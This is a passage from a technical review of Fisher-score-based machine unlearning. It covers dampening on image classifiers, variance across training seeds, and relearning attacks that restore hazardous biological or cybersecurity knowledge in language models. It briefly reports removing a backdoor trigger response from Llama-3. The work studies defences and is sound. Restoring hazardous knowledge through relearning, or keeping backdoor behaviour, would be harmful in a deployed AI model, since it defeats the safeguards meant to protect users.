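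The Fisher score describes only the effect of small changes to a weight, and shrinking a weight almost to zero is a large change. Suppose a ReLU unit computes max(x − t, 0) with a threshold t of 2. Every retained input lies between 0 and 1, where the unit is off, and every forget input is 3, where the output is 1. The score for t is then 0 on the retain set and 1 on the forget set. If the forget set is 1 per cent of the data, the score on the forget set is 100 times the score on the full data, and the rule reduces t to 0.02. The unit now switches on for nearly every retained input, despite the zero score on the retain set. At x = 0.9 the output rises from 0 to 0.88. The output on the forget inputs also rises, from 1 to 2.98. Foster and colleagues argue that dampening can only reduce a weight's contribution to the output, but that is not true of a threshold like t.

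Changes to several chosen weights can also compound. If the rule multiplies both a and b by 0.1, their product falls to a hundredth of its old value, which neither weight's diagonal score predicts.

### Results on image classifiers

Foster and colleagues used two image classifiers, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer. They measured accuracy and the share of forget examples that a membership inference attack identifies as training data. The attack guesses from the model's outputs whether an example was in the training data. The table gives results for removing the rocket class from ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100.

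| Model | Retain accuracy, % | Forget accuracy, % | Membership attack, % | Time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3 | 80.9 | 93.4 | – |
| Retrained | 72.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 1,805 |
| Dampening | 74.5 | 0 | 2.2 | 120 |
| Fisher forgetting | 1.2 | 0 | 0.0 | 28,744 |

Dampening changed only 1.7 per cent of the weights and came close to the retrained model in a fifteenth of the time. Fisher forgetting reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, a far worse result than in its inventors' own tests. The noise constant controls the trade-off between forgetting and accuracy, so an unsuitable value for the larger network could explain much of the drop. The rocket figures also slightly overstate dampening's performance, because rocket was one of the two classes on which Foster and colleagues tuned α and c.

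Removing part of a class is a harder test because the retrained model still recognises much of it. When ResNet18 was retrained without images of the sea, which belong to a broader class of natural scenes, it still classified 91.5 per cent of them correctly, and the attack identified 52.1 per cent. After dampening, the figures were 75.4 and 21.8 per cent, so dampening removed too much. It removed too little from the Vision Transformer, where the attack identified 82.2 per cent of the images, compared with 66.0 per cent for the retrained model.

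*Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) adapts the method to unlabeled data. It defines a weight's importance as the average absolute value of the derivative of ‖f(x)‖², the squared length of the model's output vector, with respect to that weight. If the outputs are logits, this score does not shrink merely because the model is confident, which is an advantage over the empirical Fisher. But the score does not reflect changes that preserve the vector's length, such as swapping the scores of two classes.

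The label-free version matched ordinary dampening in most tests and avoided some of its failures. After ordinary dampening to remove lamps, the Vision Transformer still recognised 36.9 per cent of them, while after the label-free version it recognised none. On ResNet18, using ordinary dampening to remove the class "baby" cut accuracy on the retained data to 44 per cent, although the same settings had hardly affected it when the class was "rocket".

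The threshold α also matters for the label-free version. For rockets in ResNet18, values of α from 5 to 25 removed the class completely and left retained accuracy between 74.7 and 76.1 per cent. Retained accuracy fell to 16.9 per cent at α = 1, and the model still recognised 71.9 per cent of the rockets at α = 50.

### One trained model is not enough

Most of these comparisons start from a single trained network. Dampening involves no deliberate randomness, so Foster and colleagues ran it once per task and reported most of its results without error bars. But retraining the original network from another random seed gives different weights and Fisher scores.

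Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, trained ResNet18 from 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every network. They found that the original dampening code uses the batched estimate of the Fisher, which squares the average gradient of a batch. The scores therefore depend on how the program shuffles the data, which makes the original method not quite deterministic. They tested corrected versions with the same α and c.

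The table shows how much results for removing whole classes varied between training seeds, as standard deviations in percentage points. Each standard deviation is calculated from the average variance over ten combinations of class and dataset.

| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dampening, original code | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| Dampening, corrected code | 21.3 | 9.6 |
| Label-free, original code | 0 | 3.3 |
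| Label-free, corrected code | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning on random labels | 0 | 0.2 |

With a spread of 11 points, the result from one network is weak evidence of how dampening will affect another. Estimating the corrected method's forget accuracy to within one point, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 1,700 trained networks on average.

Lanyon and colleagues write that the correction makes the methods more stable across training seeds. For ordinary dampening, this holds for retained accuracy but is badly wrong for forget accuracy. The unchanged threshold, α, is a likely cause. If a weight has a score of 1 on every example of the forgotten class and 0 on all others, and the class is 1 per cent of the data, averaging squared scores gives 1 for the forget set and 0.01 for the whole set, a ratio of 100. The old code squares batch averages instead, which with shuffled batches of 64 gives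 1 and about 0.00025, a ratio of about 3,900. It therefore inflates the ratio for any class whose gradients agree with one another. An α of 10 that suited the inflated ratios may be too strict for the corrected ones, so that some networks lose the class and others keep it. Lanyon and colleagues acknowledge that α needs retuning.

The label-free version looks much steadier, but less so when only part of a class must be forgotten. In that case, the forget accuracy of its corrected form varied by 6.6 points. It is also somewhat unclear what the code computes, because Lanyon and colleagues describe the method as dividing each ratio by the largest in its layer, a step that is not in the original paper.

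### Fisher-based unlearning of language models

Methods for language models also compare forget and retain scores, but use the comparison to guide other forms of training. Cha and colleagues introduced FILA in 2025, which divides each weight's forget score by its retain score. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) explains that FILA uses these ratios to find the part of each weight matrix most relevant to the forget set, then initializes a LoRA adapter from that part. Usually, one of the adapter's factors starts at zero, which FILA avoids. The ratio is still undefined for a weight whose retain score is zero.

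*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the division by zero. Task arithmetic removes knowledge by subtracting the weight change associated with learning it, and this version scales the subtraction for each weight by

(F_f + ε) / (F_f + F_r + 2ε)

where F_r is the retain score and ε a small positive constant. (Another version uses gradient sizes instead of Fisher scores.) A weight that only the forget set uses gets a factor near 1, and a weight that only the retain set uses gets a factor near 0. If both scores vanish, the factor is ½. With ε at one millionth, a forget score of three billionths and a retain score thirty times smaller also give almost exactly ½, so noise in tiny scores no longer matters much. But ½ is a convention, not a measurement. The method still makes half the change to a weight about which the data provide no information,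 and that change may be large.

The newest of these methods, *FIRM* (2026), is for data that several organisations hold and cannot share. Each organisation trains an adapter to forget or preserve its own data and computes a diagonal empirical Fisher. A central server then merges the adapters, using the Fisher scores to measure each weight's sensitivity and the trained changes to determine the direction. The Fisher scores cannot provide the direction because a squared gradient has no sign. But all the scores are computed at the shared pretrained weights, so they measure sensitivity only before unlearning.

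Those scores can change a good deal during removal. *AIM* (2026) removes information from a model that handles images and text, and compares the diagonal Fisher of the model's image component before and after. The cosine similarity was 0.67 to 0.79 on the retain set and 0.61 to 0.66 on the forget set. *AIM* treats the retain figure as high enough to keep using the old scores. That seems generous, because Fisher scores are never negative, so even unrelated sets of scores have a positive cosine similarity, which would average 0.5 if the scores followed an exponential distribution.

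Direct comparisons are scarce, and one is discouraging. *RapidUn* (2025) tested several methods for removing Llama-3-8B-Instruct's response to certain triggers. The triggers still worked 83 per cent of the time after a Fisher-based baseline, compared with 25 per cent after gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set. Perplexity on clean text was 45.5 in both cases, so the Fisher baseline did not preserve quality any better. Better tuning might narrow the gap, and a baseline in a paper that proposes a rival method seldom gets the most careful tuning.

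### Whether removal lasts

All the measures so far describe the model's outputs just after unlearning. Two models can have identical outputs and still differ in how quickly further training restores what they lost.

In the abx model, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 0) both give an output of zero for every input, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. If we train both models to reach a product of 1, with loss ½(ab − 1)², they behave differently. At (1, 0) the gradient is (0, −1), so b starts to rise immediately. At (0, 0) the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. The LLC is ½ at both points, and only the multiplicity differs. The Fisher matrix distinguishes them because it has an eigenvalue of 1 at (1, 0) and is zero at (0, 0).

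This protection is fragile even in the illustration. If noise shifts the second model to (0.01, 0.01), gradient descent with very small steps takes about eight times as long to bring the product to ½ as it does from (1, 0). Starting a hundred times closer to the origin only doubles that time. Real networks have many more ways to relearn, so although the example shows that where removal leaves the weights can matter, it doesn't show that any large model could be made unable to relearn.

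Dampening a single weight would leave the model near (1, 0), where the other weight is still large and training can quickly restore the first. Golatkar and colleagues found that image classifiers that had unlearned through random labels or reversed gradients soon recovered perfect performance on the forget set. Recovery took longer after Fisher forgetting, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the data.

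Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tried to make removal from language models last by changing the geometry around the unlearned weights. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, of which ASAM is a variant. To first order, this adds a multiple of the gradient's length to the forget loss. In the abx illustration, the added term is positive at (1, 0) and zero at (0, 0), so it favours (0, 0), from which relearning is slow.

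They tested the sharpness term on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge. They measured effectiveness as the share of questions the model got wrong. Before relearning, it was 0.74 with or without the term. After the lightest relearning they tried, it was 0.57 without the term and 0.70 with it. With more relearning data, the figures fell to 0.37 and 0.45. The flatter loss surface therefore slowed relearning but did not stop it. The term also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 0.44 to 0.42.

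Fan and colleagues also found that an unlearning method that changes only three layers was easier to reverse, and they suggest this is because relearning can use all the others. If they are right, dampening's selectivity could also make its effects easier to undo, even though it helps preserve performance on retained data.

Flatness does not always help removal. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) prove for a simple two-layer network that sharpness-aware training loses its usual resistance to memorising noise when it has to unlearn, and overfits the forget set almost as much as ordinary training. It does need less emphasis on the retain set to preserve accuracy. Their method for image classifiers applies sharpness-aware training to the retained data in one part of the network and maximises sharpness for the forget data in another. They report more complete removal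 of heavily memorised examples, which is a different goal from slow relearning.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied why relearning can undo unlearning. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations on the forget set and divided them into components, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. Standard unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning reversed those changes first, often by more than 90 per cent, while changes in the minor components were much more likely to remain.

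In a linear approximation, components with higher variance recover faster during relearning. After T relearning steps, a component with variance σ² has recovered a share of about 1 − exp(−rσ²T), for some constant r. When a dominant component has recovered 95 per cent, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only 3 per cent.

Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant components from the unlearning loss, so that training would act on the minor ones. They tested whether the forgotten knowledge could be recovered by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and asking about others. The original model scored 57.6 per cent on cybersecurity questions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

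| Unlearning method | After unlearning, % | After relearning, % |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| Basic, minor components only | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| Filtered gradients | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| Filtered gradients, minor components only | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang, which filters dominant components out of the gradients. Changing the loss as well lowers the score after relearning by another 5.6 points. The rise during relearning shrinks from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that reduction is because the model started with a higher score. In a control, removing the same number of middle-ranked or random components from the loss gave relearned scores of about 37 per cent, no better than filtering alone, which supports the explanation.

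They found that sharpness-aware training helped only sometimes, and not by much. Their relearning test used most of the forget set, far more than Fan and colleagues used in their lightest test. The two results may therefore be compatible, with flatness delaying recovery under light retraining but doing much less against longer retraining.

Neither group tested a Fisher-based method, but the result of Xiao and colleagues is a reason for concern about such methods. A layer's Fisher entries grow with the variance of its inputs, so a high forget score tends to mark weights that carry the dominant components. The forget data can change the outputs fastest through these weights, and relearning on similar data can use them again. Dividing by the retain score excludes the weights that both sets share, but it does not favour changes that are slow to reverse.
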